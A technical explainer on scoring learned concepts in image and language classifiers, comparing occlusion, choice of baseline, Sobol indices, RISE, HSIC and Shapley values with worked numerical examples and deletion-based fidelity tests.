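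| Concepts | Logit with both | Score from removing one | Score from adding one | Drop when both are absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow colour, dimpled surface | 10 | 0 each | 10 each | 10 |
| Stripes, horse-shaped body | 8 | 8 each | 0 each | 8 |

Running both procedures takes roughly twice as much computation as running one. If a concept's two scores differ greatly, its effect depends on the other concepts.

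A linear head causes neither problem, because each concept adds a fixed amount to the logit, equal to uᵢ times the product of its direction and the class weights. Occlusion scores for a logit at the penultimate layer therefore avoid both problems, but scores for a probability do not. Suppose two concepts each add 5 to a logit, and the only other class has a logit of 0. The probability is 0.99995 with both concepts, 0.993 with one, and 0.5 with neither. Each concept scores less than 0.01, although removing both lowers the probability by almost 0.5.

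Redundancy also occurs in real networks. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remove three components that help the language model GPT-2-small produce a correct name. This reduces that name's lead over the wrong one, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup components compensate. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, derivative and single-removal effect as a component that does nothing, so no score that uses only those three measurements can distinguish them.

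### Removing concepts in pairs or groups

Removing two concepts together reveals many of these cases. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the drops in output from removing each concept alone, and Δ₁₂ is the drop from removing both, their interaction is

I₁₂ = Δ₁₂ − Δ₁ − Δ₂

The two peel concepts have an interaction of 10 − 0 − 0 = 10, and the two zebra concepts have an interaction of 8 − 8 − 8 = −8. A positive value means the concepts can stand in for each other, and a negative value means they depend on each other.

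The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the dictionary. A dictionary of 25 concepts has 300 pairs, so scoring all the concepts and pairs takes 326 passes per image, compared with 26 for the concepts alone. A dictionary of 50 concepts has 1,225 pairs. Pair scores can still miss redundancy among three or more concepts. If the lemon's peel were split into three concepts with 2 units each, removing any two would leave the logit at 10, and every pair would have an interaction of zero. Testing every possible combination of the 25 concepts would take more than 33 million passes.

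Gong and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. They remove a chosen set of components, score every remaining component again, and look for those whose effect has grown. This takes about two passes per candidate, however large the removed set is. In the GPT-2 example, the growth in effect separated the known backups from other components with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single removal. But the method depends on choosing the right set. Other sets of three components that did similar damage gave an average AUC of 0.40.

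The few highest-ranked concepts are an obvious first set to remove together. Concepts with similar directions are also worth removing as a group, since the factorisation may have split one property among them. A group score doesn't divide the effect among the members, whereas Shapley values do so by averaging each concept's effect over all subsets of the others. Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating all 2ᵏ subsets of the k concepts.

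### Choosing the baseline

Four baselines are natural candidates for concept coefficients:

- Zero: the coefficient becomes 0.
- Mean: the coefficient becomes its average over a reference set of images.
- Resampled: the analyst copies the coefficient from other images, one at a time, and averages the outputs.
- Conditional: the analyst does the same, but only with images whose other coefficients are similar.

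Covert and colleagues list all four for input features, along with blurring, generated replacements, and separate models trained without the feature. They count a feature as fully removed only if the output no longer depends on its original value. Blurring fails this test because a large object, such as a mountain, is still visible in a blurred photograph. Halving a concept's coefficient would also fail the test.

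An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. The "lemon" logit is 5 · min(peel, 2) + 12 · leaves. The photograph being explained has 3 units of peel and 1 of leaves, so its logit is 22. Of the four reference photographs, two contain neither concept, one has 1 unit of each, and one has 3 units of peel and 1 of leaves. For the conditional baseline, the analyst uses only the two that contain both concepts, as the photograph being explained does.

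| Baseline | Peel score | Leaves score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 12 | Leaves |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | Leaves |
| Resampled | 6.25 | 6 | Peel |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 0 | Peel |

Peel gets different scores under the mean and resampled baselines because the head is nonlinear. An average amount of peel, 1 unit, contributes 5 to the logit, but the average contribution over the four photographs is 3.75. The conditional score for leaves is 0, even though leaves have a large weight in the head, because the comparable photographs all have the same amount of leaves. A conditional score measures only what a concept contributes beyond what the other concepts predict.

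The mean baseline also changes the score of an absent concept. In a photograph with no leaves, setting the leaf coefficient to the mean adds half a unit and raises the logit by 6, so leaves score −6. This score correctly describes how the photograph compares with an average one, but a reader could easily take it to mean that leaves count against "lemon".

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, explains the difference between the zero and mean baselines by splitting an activation into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Replacing the activation with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation. With the mean baseline, a concept present in equal amounts throughout a class therefore scores zero if the mean comes from that class, but not necessarily if it comes from the whole dataset. The analyst has to report which data the mean was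 computed from, along with the baseline.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component of a language model. The choice between zero and the mean as a baseline matters more when the mean is further from zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the drops in accuracy under the two baselines correlated at 0.988 or higher in five language models whose mean activations were close to zero. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means were often far from zero. NMF coefficients cannot be negative, so only a rare or weak concept has a mean near zero. For common concepts, the two baselines could therefore disagree substantially.

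### Activations the network never produces

The head was trained on activations that the encoder computed from real images. Removing a concept can create an activation unlike any of those, and the head's output for it may be unreliable. For example, if every zebra photograph contains both stripes and a horse-shaped body, a zebra's activation without the stripes may differ from all the training activations. Some of the change in output may then come from that difference rather than from the loss of the stripes.

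With PCA, removing a concept can leave an activation that the network could never produce. For example, two units that follow a ReLU might have activations (1, 3), with perpendicular concept directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Ignoring centring, the coefficients are 2.6 and 1.8. Removing the first concept leaves (−1.08, 1.44), but a ReLU never outputs a negative number. NMF avoids this problem because it only adds non-negative numbers. K-means gives each activation a single non-zero coefficient, so setting it to zero leaves a vector of zeros.

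Reconstruction moves activations away from the real ones even before occlusion removes any concept. Fel and colleagues measured the distance from each reconstructed activation to its nearest real neighbours. On ResNet50, this was 0.36 for PCA and 0.29 for both NMF and k-means. Repeating the measurement after each removal would show which scores are computed from the least realistic activations.

The mean and resampled baselines give each coefficient a more typical value, but the combination of coefficients can still be unrealistic. Conditional replacement addresses this problem. Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, though they also say that it is hard to compute. With 25 concepts, few images will match on the other 24, so the analyst has to accept loose matches or train a model to generate replacements.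 Conditional replacement can also hide a concept that the head uses if it is correlated with others, as the zero for leaves showed. An analyst who wants to know which concepts the head uses may therefore prefer a less realistic baseline.

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) describes a reliability measure by Bluecher and colleagues that records how confident the model remains in its original class after occlusion. Both unrealistic inputs and the removal of real evidence tend to lower that confidence, so the measure is more useful for comparing baselines on the same set of removals than for judging a single score.

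### A benchmark on flood images

Schlegel and Hänsch's benchmark, published in July 2026, tests how the replacement affects occlusion of input image patches, not concepts. The network labels each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. The researchers trained and tested it on about 450 hand-labelled images of eleven floods. They dropped test images with heavy cloud cover, which left 44 for the evaluation.

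They used square patches 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide and irregular patches that followed outlines in the image. They also tried five replacements for the patches: the lowest pixel value in the image, the average background value, a constant drawn from the surrounding pixels, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in random order. A patch's score was the average drop in the probability of water over the area the network had labelled as water, excluding the patch itself.

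Replacing patches with the lowest pixel value gave misleading results. Water looks dark in radar images, so this replacement puts something like water onto dry land. Background patches generally scored higher than water patches in all five groups of scenes. The researchers then deleted regions in order of their scores and tracked the overlap between predicted and labelled water, where 1 is perfect. The overlap stayed near 0.8 until the deletion reached the water, then fell sharply, so the patches with the highest scores were evidently not the most important to the network's predictions. The fall came after about 60 per cent of the ranked regions had been deleted in the scenes with the most water, and after 85 to 95 per cent in some drier groups.

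Replacing a patch with average background, a local constant or a patch from another image gave similar maps, probably because most pixels in the dataset are background and all three usually insert something like it. With these replacements, water patches had negative scores in the group of scenes with the most water and positive scores in the group with the next most. This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers formed the groups partly from the relevance scores. Shuffling the pixels within a patch mostly highlighted shorelines. It did well in the deletion test on scenes with small, scattered areas of water, but the researchers suspect this was a coincidence, because shuffling a patch larger than a stream destroys the stream's outline.

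When the researchers deleted regions by adding random noise in the deletion test, the network labelled those regions as water whatever they had shown before. They therefore replaced water with the image's average background, and background with its average water. Replacing water with the average background is also one of the five replacements being compared, so the deletion test may have favoured it. No replacement was best in every group of scenes.

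The study used one network and a small set of images, so its figures don't apply to concepts, but concept occlusion can cause the same mistake as the dark patches. A mean or resampled baseline can add a concept to an image that had little of it, just as the lowest pixel value added water to dry land. A zero baseline under NMF can only subtract from the activation.

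## Sobol scores and related random-mask scores

Sobol indices take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol and come from sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to find out which inputs to a simulation most affect its result. To score concepts this way, the analyst multiplies each coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and records the output:

Y = g((u ⊙ m)Vᵀ)

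Here ⊙ multiplies each coefficient uᵢ by its mask mᵢ. A mask of 1 keeps the concept at full strength, 0.5 halves it and 0 removes it. The output varies across many sets of masks, and a concept is important if its mask accounts for much of that variation. Occlusion tests each concept only with all the others intact, while random masks also test it with the others weakened or almost removed.

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) computed Sobol scores for regions of an image. *CRAFT* (Fel and colleagues) computed them for concepts, and *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) did so for concepts in language models that classify reviews.

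### Splitting the variance

The Hoeffding decomposition writes the output as a constant, plus one term for each concept, one for each pair, and so on up to a term for all k concepts together:

Y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(mᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(mᵢ, mⱼ) + … + f₁…ₖ(m₁, …, mₖ)

The constant f₀ is the average output. The term for one concept, fᵢ = E[Y | mᵢ] − f₀, measures how far the average moves when mask i has a particular value and the others vary freely. The term for a pair is whatever the two single terms fail to explain, fᵢⱼ = E[Y | mᵢ, mⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀, and larger groups follow the same pattern. Because the masks are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

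Var(Y) = Σ Var(fᵢ) + Σ Var(fᵢⱼ) + … + Var(f₁…ₖ)

Dividing each variance on the right by Var(Y) gives the Sobol index of that concept or group. These shares add up to 1.

The "zebra" logit from the section on occlusion is 8 · min(u₁, u₂), with one unit each of stripes and horse-shaped body. Under uniform random masks, the stripes and the body each account for 40 per cent of its variance on their own, and their interaction accounts for the other 20 per cent.

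The **first-order index** Sᵢ is a concept's share on its own, here 0.4. The **total index** Tᵢ also includes the share of every group that contains the concept, so here it is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It has a second, more useful form:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except mᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

To compute the total index for mask i, the analyst fixes all the other masks, measures how much the output varies as mask i changes, and averages the result over many settings of the others. This is practical because the analyst doesn't need to estimate the share of every group separately.

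The two total indices for the zebra add up to 1.2, because the 20 per cent that belongs to the pair counts towards both concepts. A share that belonged to three concepts would count three times. Total indices therefore add up to 1 only when there are no interactions, so they should not be read as parts of a whole.

The gap between a concept's total and first-order indices measures how much it interacts with the others, but not the kind of interaction. The two lemon peel concepts, with 2 units each and a logit of 5 · min(u₁ + u₂, 2), have first-order indices of 0.4 and total indices of 0.6. This is an improvement on occlusion, which scored both at 0. But these indices are the same as those of the zebra concepts, even though either peel concept can replace the other and both zebra concepts are needed. Removing the concepts in pairs distinguishes the two cases.

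Including interactions clearly helped when scoring image regions. Fel and colleagues deleted pixels in order of their scores and measured how quickly the network's output fell, with lower numbers meaning a faster fall. On ResNet50V2, the total index, which includes interactions, scored 0.121, and the first-order index scored 0.170. The total index was also better on the three other networks.

### Estimating the total index

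The usual procedure compares pairs of runs that differ in a single mask:

1. Draw two independent matrices of masks, A and B, each with N rows and k columns.
2. For each concept i, make a copy of A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call the copy C⁽ⁱ⁾.
3. Run the head on every row of A and of each C⁽ⁱ⁾.
4. Compute the variance V̂ of the outputs from A, and then the index for each concept:

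T̂ᵢ = (1/2N) · Σⱼ (y(Aⱼ) − y(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² ÷ V̂

Here y(Aⱼ) is the output with the masks in row j of A. Row j of C⁽ⁱ⁾ has the same masks except for concept i, so any difference in output is due to that concept. The formula halves the squared difference because two independent draws from a distribution with variance σ² have an average squared difference of 2σ². If a concept has a coefficient of zero, changing its mask doesn't change the output, so the formula gives it an index of 0 with no sampling error.

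This is the Jansen estimator, published in 1999. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compared several formulas while randomly varying the test function, the number of runs and other conditions. Jansen's was among the most accurate both for ranking inputs and for estimating their indices. It is also the default for total indices in *sensobol* (2021), an R package.

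The total indices require N(k + 1) evaluations of the head. With 25 concepts, the number in *CRAFT*, and N = 32, that is 832 evaluations, compared with 26 for occlusion. The encoder runs only once, so the cost is modest when the layer is close to the output. Fel and colleagues give the cost as N(k + 2) because they also run the head on B, which only the first-order index needs:

Ŝᵢ = 1 − (1/2N) · Σⱼ (y(Bⱼ) − y(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² ÷ V̂

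Rows of B and C⁽ⁱ⁾ share only mask i, so the less their outputs differ, the more that mask determines on its own. It is easy to use the wrong pair of matrices when combining code from different sources. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026), for example, pairs A with C⁽ⁱ⁾ for the first-order index and B with C⁽ⁱ⁾ for the total, which is correct if C⁽ⁱ⁾ is a copy of B with one column from A. Using the wrong pair for the total index returns 1 − Sᵢ, which ranks the concepts roughly in reverse. A simple check is to set one coefficient to zero and confirm that its index is zero.

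Fel and colleagues took the masks from a quasi-random sequence, also invented by Sobol, instead of drawing them independently. This sequence covers the range of possible masks more evenly than random draws do, so the estimates usually converge with fewer rows. A and B must still be independent of each other, so software usually draws one sequence with 2k columns and assigns half of them to each matrix.

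### How accurate 32 rows are

In their 2023 comparison of concept scores, Fel and colleagues used N = 32, which they call 32 designs. The direct evidence on whether this is enough comes from earlier work on pixels. With 121 image regions, the deletion score on ResNet50V2 improved from 0.151 at 4 rows to 0.123 at 16 and 0.121 at 32, and adding rows beyond about 20 made almost no difference.

The ranking itself took longer to stabilize. In a separate test with 49 regions, Fel and colleagues compared each ranking with one computed from 10,000 runs of the network. The rank correlation was 0.8 after 1,000 runs (about 20 rows) and 0.97 after 7,000 runs (about 137 rows). So the lower ranks are probably still changing at 32 rows, but this barely affects the deletion score, which depends mostly on the top of the ranking.

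A simple case gives an idea of the error for concepts. Suppose the concepts don't interact, each one's effect is proportional to its mask, and the masks are ordinary uniform random numbers. The standard error of the Jansen numerator is then about 1.18/√N of its value, which is 21 per cent at N = 32. For two concepts with true indices of 0.30 and 0.25, and a dictionary of 25 concepts, this gives:

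| Rows, N | Head evaluations | Standard error of the 0.30 index | Chance of ranking the two in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 832 | 0.063 | 27% |
| 128 | 3,328 | 0.031 | 11% |
| 512 | 13,312 | 0.016 | 1% |

These figures leave out the error in V̂, which is roughly a quarter of its value at 32 rows. That error scales every index by the same factor, so it changes their values but not their order. Errors should be smaller than the table shows with quasi-random masks, and can be larger when concepts interact strongly. With 32 rows, an analyst can identify a dominant concept, but the order of two concepts with similar scores is unreliable.

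*Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes that an estimated total index can be smaller than the estimated first-order index, which is impossible for the true values. When this happens, the gap between the two estimates does not measure interactions, and the analyst needs more rows.

Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval for each index without running the head again. The analyst draws N rows with replacement from the N already evaluated, keeping each row of A together with the matching rows of every C⁽ⁱ⁾, and recomputes all the indices. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of a concept's values form its interval. To compare two concepts, it is better to compute the difference between their indices in each repetition and check whether the interval for the difference includes zero, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the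 order is fairly certain.

The bootstrap treats the rows as independent, but quasi-random rows are not, so its intervals will often be too wide. A cleaner method is to repeat the whole estimate with perhaps ten different randomisations of the sequence, a standard option called scrambling. The spread of the ten results then gives the standard error of their mean. With 25 concepts and 32 rows per repeat, the ten repeats take 8,320 head evaluations.

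### No direction and no units

A variance is never negative, so a Sobol index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the output. This is clearest with a linear head. If concept i adds cᵢ to the logit, its index is

Tᵢ = cᵢ² ÷ Σⱼ cⱼ²

A concept that lowers the logit by 3 therefore gets the same index as one that raises it by 3. The formula also gives the exact index for a logit at the penultimate layer, so estimating it with random masks would only add noise.

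Fel and colleagues proposed a signed version, which multiplies the total index by the sign of the occlusion score. They recommend it for photographs that contain several kinds of object, where covering a different object may cause most of the variance. In a test of whether the highest-scoring pixel fell on the named object, the signed version did better than the unsigned index in three of four combinations of network and dataset. The exception was ResNet50 on the Pascal VOC photographs, where it scored 86.7 per cent against 89.6. On ImageNet, where photographs usually show one main object, the signed version did worse in the deletion test on all four networks.

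The signed version handles redundant concepts poorly. Each of the two peel concepts has an occlusion score of 0, and the sign of 0 is 0, so the signed index is also 0. Multiplying by the sign discards the evidence from the random masks. The analyst can get a better sign from the existing runs, without new evaluations, by checking across the rows whether the output tends to rise or fall when only mask i increases.

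Dividing by the total variance removes the units. If the zebra logit were 0.08 · min(u₁, u₂) instead of 8 · min(u₁, u₂), both total indices would still be 0.6, although the concepts would hardly affect the output. *Estimating Shapley Effects in Big-Data Emulation and Regression Settings* (2023) avoids this by leaving the indices undivided. The square root of an undivided total index is in the units of the output, about 1.5 logits for the stripes in the original example. Reporting Var(Y) beside the ordinary indices also keeps the information about scale.

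The lack of units also matters when an analyst averages local indices over a class, because an image whose output barely changes under the masks counts as much as one whose output changes by 10 logits. To give the second image more weight, the analyst can average the numerators and the variances separately over all the images, then divide the average numerator by the average variance.

### How the masks affect the index

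A Sobol index describes the output under one distribution of masks, and a different distribution can change the concept ranking. Uniform masks leave each concept at half strength on average. With 25 concepts, the chance that all 25 mask values are above 0.5 is about 1 in 33 million, so the head almost never receives an activation close to the original. If the masked activations rarely keep the original label, the index mostly describes how the network treats weakened evidence, so it is worth recording how often they keep it.

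Masks that stay close to 1 would cause the opposite problem. In the close-up lemon photograph from the section on gradients, the logit is 5 · min(u, 2) and u = 4, so the logit changes only when the mask falls below 0.5. Masks between 0.9 and 1 would give the peel an index of zero, as the plain gradient did.

Binary masks show how this choice connects Sobol indices to occlusion. Suppose each mask keeps its concept with probability q. With the other masks fixed, the variance due to mask i is q(1 − q) times the square of the drop in output from removing concept i. As q approaches 1, the other concepts are nearly always present, so that drop becomes the occlusion score and the total index ranks the concepts by squared occlusion. At q = 0.5, every combination of the other concepts is equally likely. The value of q therefore sets how many of the other concepts are missing, on average, when a concept's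 effect is measured.

An experiment on film reviews by Fel and colleagues illustrates this. They scored single words in 1,000 sentences, then deleted up to 20 words per sentence in order of importance. A word can't be half removed, so when computing Sobol scores they removed every word whose mask value was below 0.5, about half of the words each time. On the language model BERT, Sobol's deletion score was 0.662, compared with 0.531 for occlusion (lower is better). When they removed only words with mask values below 0.05, it improved to 0.527. The formula predicts this, because keeping 95 per cent of the words makes the two methods nearly the same.

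The results for images look quite different, but the comparison with occlusion is doubtful. Occlusion's deletion score on ResNet50V2 was 0.350, much worse than the 0.235 from deleting pixels at random, and it was also worse than random on the other three networks. Ignoring interactions would make a ranking less accurate but shouldn't make it worse than chance, so the way the researchers ran occlusion may partly explain this result. The comparison with integrated gradients is more informative. Sobol indices were slightly better on ResNet50V2, at 0.121 against 0.123, and slightly worse on the other three networks.

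A concept coefficient can take any value, so Jourdan and colleagues could return to continuous masks when they scored concepts in text. But they used occlusion to find which words had activated each concept, citing the results on film reviews.

### Concepts that occur together

The Hoeffding decomposition requires independent inputs. The masks are independent because the analyst draws them that way, but concepts in real images often occur together. As with occlusion, some masked activations are therefore ones that the encoder never produces, such as strong stripes with almost no horse-shaped body.

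The analyst could instead draw the coefficients from real images, which keeps the natural combinations but makes the inputs dependent. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) notes that Sobol indices are hard to interpret in this case, although statisticians have proposed many variants for it. In particular, the total index can be smaller than the first-order index. If stripes and body always had equal coefficients, fixing one would leave the other unable to vary, so both total indices would be 0 even if the two concepts determined the whole output. The conditional baseline for occlusion has the same weakness.

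Another option is to give concepts that nearly always occur together a single shared mask. The groups then have independent masks, so the decomposition still holds, and the head receives fewer unrealistic mixtures. This also reduces the number of evaluations, but gives one index per group instead of one per concept.

### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) also applies random masks, but averages the output instead of analysing its variance. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced it for images. In the concept version, the score is the average output when concept i is fully present and the other masks are random:

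φᵢ(u) = E[g((u ⊙ m)Vᵀ) | mᵢ = 1]

One set of N masked runs provides the scores for all the concepts, however many there are. The score is in the units of the output, and it distinguishes helpful concepts from harmful ones only by comparison with the other scores. Fel and colleagues show that, with a linear head and no constant term, the score equals half the logit plus half the concept's own contribution. If the logit is 9, a peel concept that adds 6 scores 7.5 and a table concept that subtracts 1 scores 4. The order is right, but a reader could easily mistake the 4 for support for the class. Subtracting the average output when the concept is absent recovers the two contributions, 6 and −1.

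A uniform mask is almost never exactly 1, so the formula works directly only with masks that are 0 or 1. For other masks, the standard method is to weight each output by mᵢ and divide by the average mask. Covert and colleagues point out that, unless the masks are 0 or 1, the result differs from the average output with the feature included. With uniform masks and a linear head, the weighted version still ranks the concepts correctly, but the differences between their scores are a third as large, so they are harder to separate from noise.

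That noise is considerable because every output in the average also depends on all the other masks. The Jansen estimator avoids much of it by comparing runs in which those masks are the same. In the test with 49 image regions, RISE's rank correlation with its own 10,000-run ranking was 0.65 after 1,000 runs and only 0.73 after 7,000. The Sobol ranking had reached 0.97 by 7,000 runs.

### HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures whether two quantities are statistically dependent. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, used it to score patches of an image. For concepts, the analyst draws N masks of zeros and ones, runs the head on each, and computes

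φᵢ(u) = Tr(KHLH) ÷ (N − 1)²

K and L are N × N tables of similarities between runs. An entry of K is large if concept i had the same mask in both runs, and an entry of L is large if the two outputs were close. The matrix H subtracts the row and column averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The score is high when runs with the same mask for concept i also tend to have similar outputs. As with RISE, the same N runs can be used to score every concept.

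HSIC can detect effects that a comparison of averages would miss, such as a concept that makes the output more variable but leaves its mean unchanged. Like a Sobol index, it has no sign. Its size depends on the analyst's choice of similarity function, and estimates for irrelevant concepts are usually a little above zero. Shuffling the outputs among the runs and recomputing the score many times shows how large it can get by chance.

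The basic HSIC score considers each concept's mask alone, so it can miss a pure interaction. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present and 0 otherwise, and each mask is 1 half the time. Knowing one mask then doesn't help predict the output, so both HSIC scores are zero, while both total Sobol indices are 1. Novello and colleagues mention a total version of HSIC that includes interactions, but they found no significant advantage in using it. Real image classifiers may rarely contain interactions this extreme.

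### Shapley values and Shapley effects

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. The analyst adds the concepts one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes a chosen quantity v. A concept's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = E[v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of concepts that come before i. The choice of v leads to two different scores.

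If v is the output when only the concepts in the set are present, the result is the ordinary Shapley value, which the SHAP method computes for input features. Shapley values are signed, have the units of the output, and add up to the difference between the output with all the concepts and the output with none. The two zebra concepts get 4 each and the two peel concepts 5 each, so Shapley values avoid both of occlusion's errors on these pairs. The analyst can estimate them by sampling random orders of the concepts instead of evaluating every subset. Each order takes k + 1 head evaluations and gives one change in output for every concept, so N orders take as many evaluations as the Jansen estimator with N rows.

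If v is instead the share of the output's variance that the masks in the set explain, the result is the **Shapley effect**. Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as slices of a pie. Owen's *Sobol' Indices and Shapley Value* (2014) connects them to Sobol indices. With independent inputs, the Shapley effect takes the share that belongs to each group and divides it equally among the group's members. The first-order index gives a concept none of these joint shares, while the total index gives it all of them, so the Shapley effect must lie between the two:

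Sᵢ ≤ Shapley effect ≤ Tᵢ

For the zebra, the two concepts share the pair's 20 per cent equally, so each has a Shapley effect of 0.5, halfway between its first-order index of 0.4 and its total index of 0.6. If a concept's two indices are close, they give its Shapley effect almost exactly, and the analyst can estimate both indices from the same N(k + 2) evaluations.

A drawback of the equal split is that a variable's Shapley value can change when other variables are added to the analysis. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) illustrates this with data on people's sex, race and education. When sex was the only variable, its Shapley value equalled its total index. Adding race and education lowered the Shapley value by half of the interaction between sex and education. Shapley values were considerably less stable than total indices across these choices. A concept's Shapley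 effect can change in the same way when the analyst masks additional concepts, so it is only comparable between analyses that mask the same set.

Shapley effects have a clearer advantage when the inputs are dependent, because they remain well defined and non-negative, as Owen and Prieur (2016) show in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. If stripes and body always had equal coefficients, each would get half of the variance instead of a total index of 0. An analyst who draws coefficients from real images should therefore prefer Shapley effects to total indices, but will need many more evaluations and enough similar images to estimate how the concepts vary together. Even then, the equal split can credit a concept that the head ignores if it always appears with one that the head uses.

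## The same concepts scored by each method, with numbers

At the penultimate layer the head is linear, so the logit is a sum with one term for each concept:

y = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₖuₖ + b

The concept weight wᵢ is the dot product of the direction vᵢ and the class's weights, and b is a constant called the bias. The product wᵢuᵢ is the concept's contribution. Suppose the bias is 0, and the photograph shows an uncut lemon with leaves on a wooden table. The "lemon" logit depends on four concepts:

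| Concept | Coefficient uᵢ | Weight wᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peel texture | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Wooden table | 1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Leaves | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Cut wedge | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The logit is 3 − 2.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5.

### Scores at a linear head

The plain gradient returns the weights, (1.5, −2.5, 0.25, 5), so it ranks the cut wedge first even though the photograph doesn't contain one. SmoothGrad gives the same four numbers, because averaging a constant gradient over noise doesn't change it. VarGrad gives every concept 0, because a constant has no variance. The TCAV scores are (1, 0, 1, 1), so peel texture ties with the missing wedge and with leaves, which contribute a third as much as peel texture.

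Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all return the contributions, (3, −2.5, 1, 0). The reason is easiest to see from a formula by Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, which writes occlusion as the input times an average derivative. All three scores then multiply uᵢ by a derivative, and they differ only in where they take it:

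- Gradient times input uses the derivative at the image's own coefficients.
- Integrated Gradients averages it while all the coefficients grow together from zero.
- Occlusion averages it while coefficient i grows from zero and the others stay at their full values.

On a linear head the derivative is wᵢ everywhere, so the three scores agree.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between weights and contributions with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar earns more in the second investment, but if the person has put 100 dollars into the first and 1 into the second, the first accounts for 105 of the final 115 dollars.

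RISE scores each concept as half the logit plus half the concept's contribution, which gives (2.25, −0.5, 1.25, 0.75) and ranks the concepts in the same order as their contributions. Each concept's total Sobol index is its squared contribution (9, 6.25, 1 and 0) divided by the sum of the squares, 16.25, which gives (0.55, 0.38, 0.06, 0).

Fel and colleagues give ½wᵢuᵢ as the closed form for Integrated Gradients, and Fel repeats it in his thesis, but direct integration gives wᵢuᵢ. The extra ½ appears because their derivation differentiates with respect to the final coefficients u instead of the coefficients at the current point on the path. This multiplies the derivative by the position on the path, which averages ½. With the extra ½, the four scores would add up to 0.75 instead of the logit, 1.5. It doesn't change the rankings or the theorems below.

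### Removing the concepts in order

Three tests check whether the scores match the head's behaviour. C-Deletion sets concepts to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and a lower output is better. C-Insertion starts with all concepts at zero and restores them in the same order, and a higher output is better. C-µFidelity removes random groups of concepts of a fixed size and correlates the drop in output with the sum of each group's scores.

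Occlusion ranks the concepts as peel, leaves, wedge, table. Removing them in that order takes the logit from 1.5 to −1.5, −2.5, −2.5 and then 0. The Sobol order is peel, table, leaves, wedge, which takes the logit from 1.5 to −1.5, 1, 0 and 0. The logit rises when the table is removed because the table had been lowering it.

| Score | C-Deletion, average output | C-Insertion, average output | C-µFidelity |
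|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE | −1.0 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Plain gradient | −0.2 | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| Total Sobol | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.21 |

A random order would average 0.75 on each of the first two tests, so the Sobol order is better than chance but well short of the best. Fel and colleagues proved that, at the penultimate layer, no score can outperform the four in the top row on any of the three tests.

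For C-Deletion there is a short proof. A concept removed at step r is still present in r of the recorded outputs, counting the one before any removal. With zero bias, the sum of the outputs is therefore

Σ rᵢwᵢuᵢ

This is smallest when contributions are removed in order from largest to smallest. The published proof uses matroids, structures in which picking the best available item at each step always leads to the best set. It shows that this order is optimal at every step as well as on average, because the n largest contributions are always the best n to remove and include the best n − 1.

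With a linear head, C-Insertion gives no information beyond C-Deletion. For any order of concepts, the output after removing the first n and the output after inserting the first n add up to the same number, here 1.5, so the two averages in each row of the table also add up to 1.5.

C-µFidelity has a stricter condition. Over all groups of one size, it equals the ordinary correlation between the scores and the contributions, whatever the size. It is 1 only if the score is a positive multiple of the contribution plus a constant. RISE meets this condition, but only because the groups all have the same size. If the sizes varied, its constant, half the logit per concept, would raise the totals of the larger groups.

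### What the theorems require

Fel and colleagues stress that their proof depends on linearity and holds only at the penultimate layer. They also assume that the output is a logit. If the output is instead a probability over two classes, the best order for C-Deletion ranks concepts by their contribution to the difference between the two logits, because the probability rises with that difference. With more classes, no single sum determines the probability, so the guarantee no longer holds.

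The score and the test must use the same baseline. Suppose every concept in the lemon example has an average coefficient of 1, and the analyst uses that average as the baseline for the occlusion scores. The scores become (1.5, 0, 0.75, −5), which ranks the table above the wedge. If C-Deletion still sets concepts to zero, the average output is −0.5 instead of −1.0.

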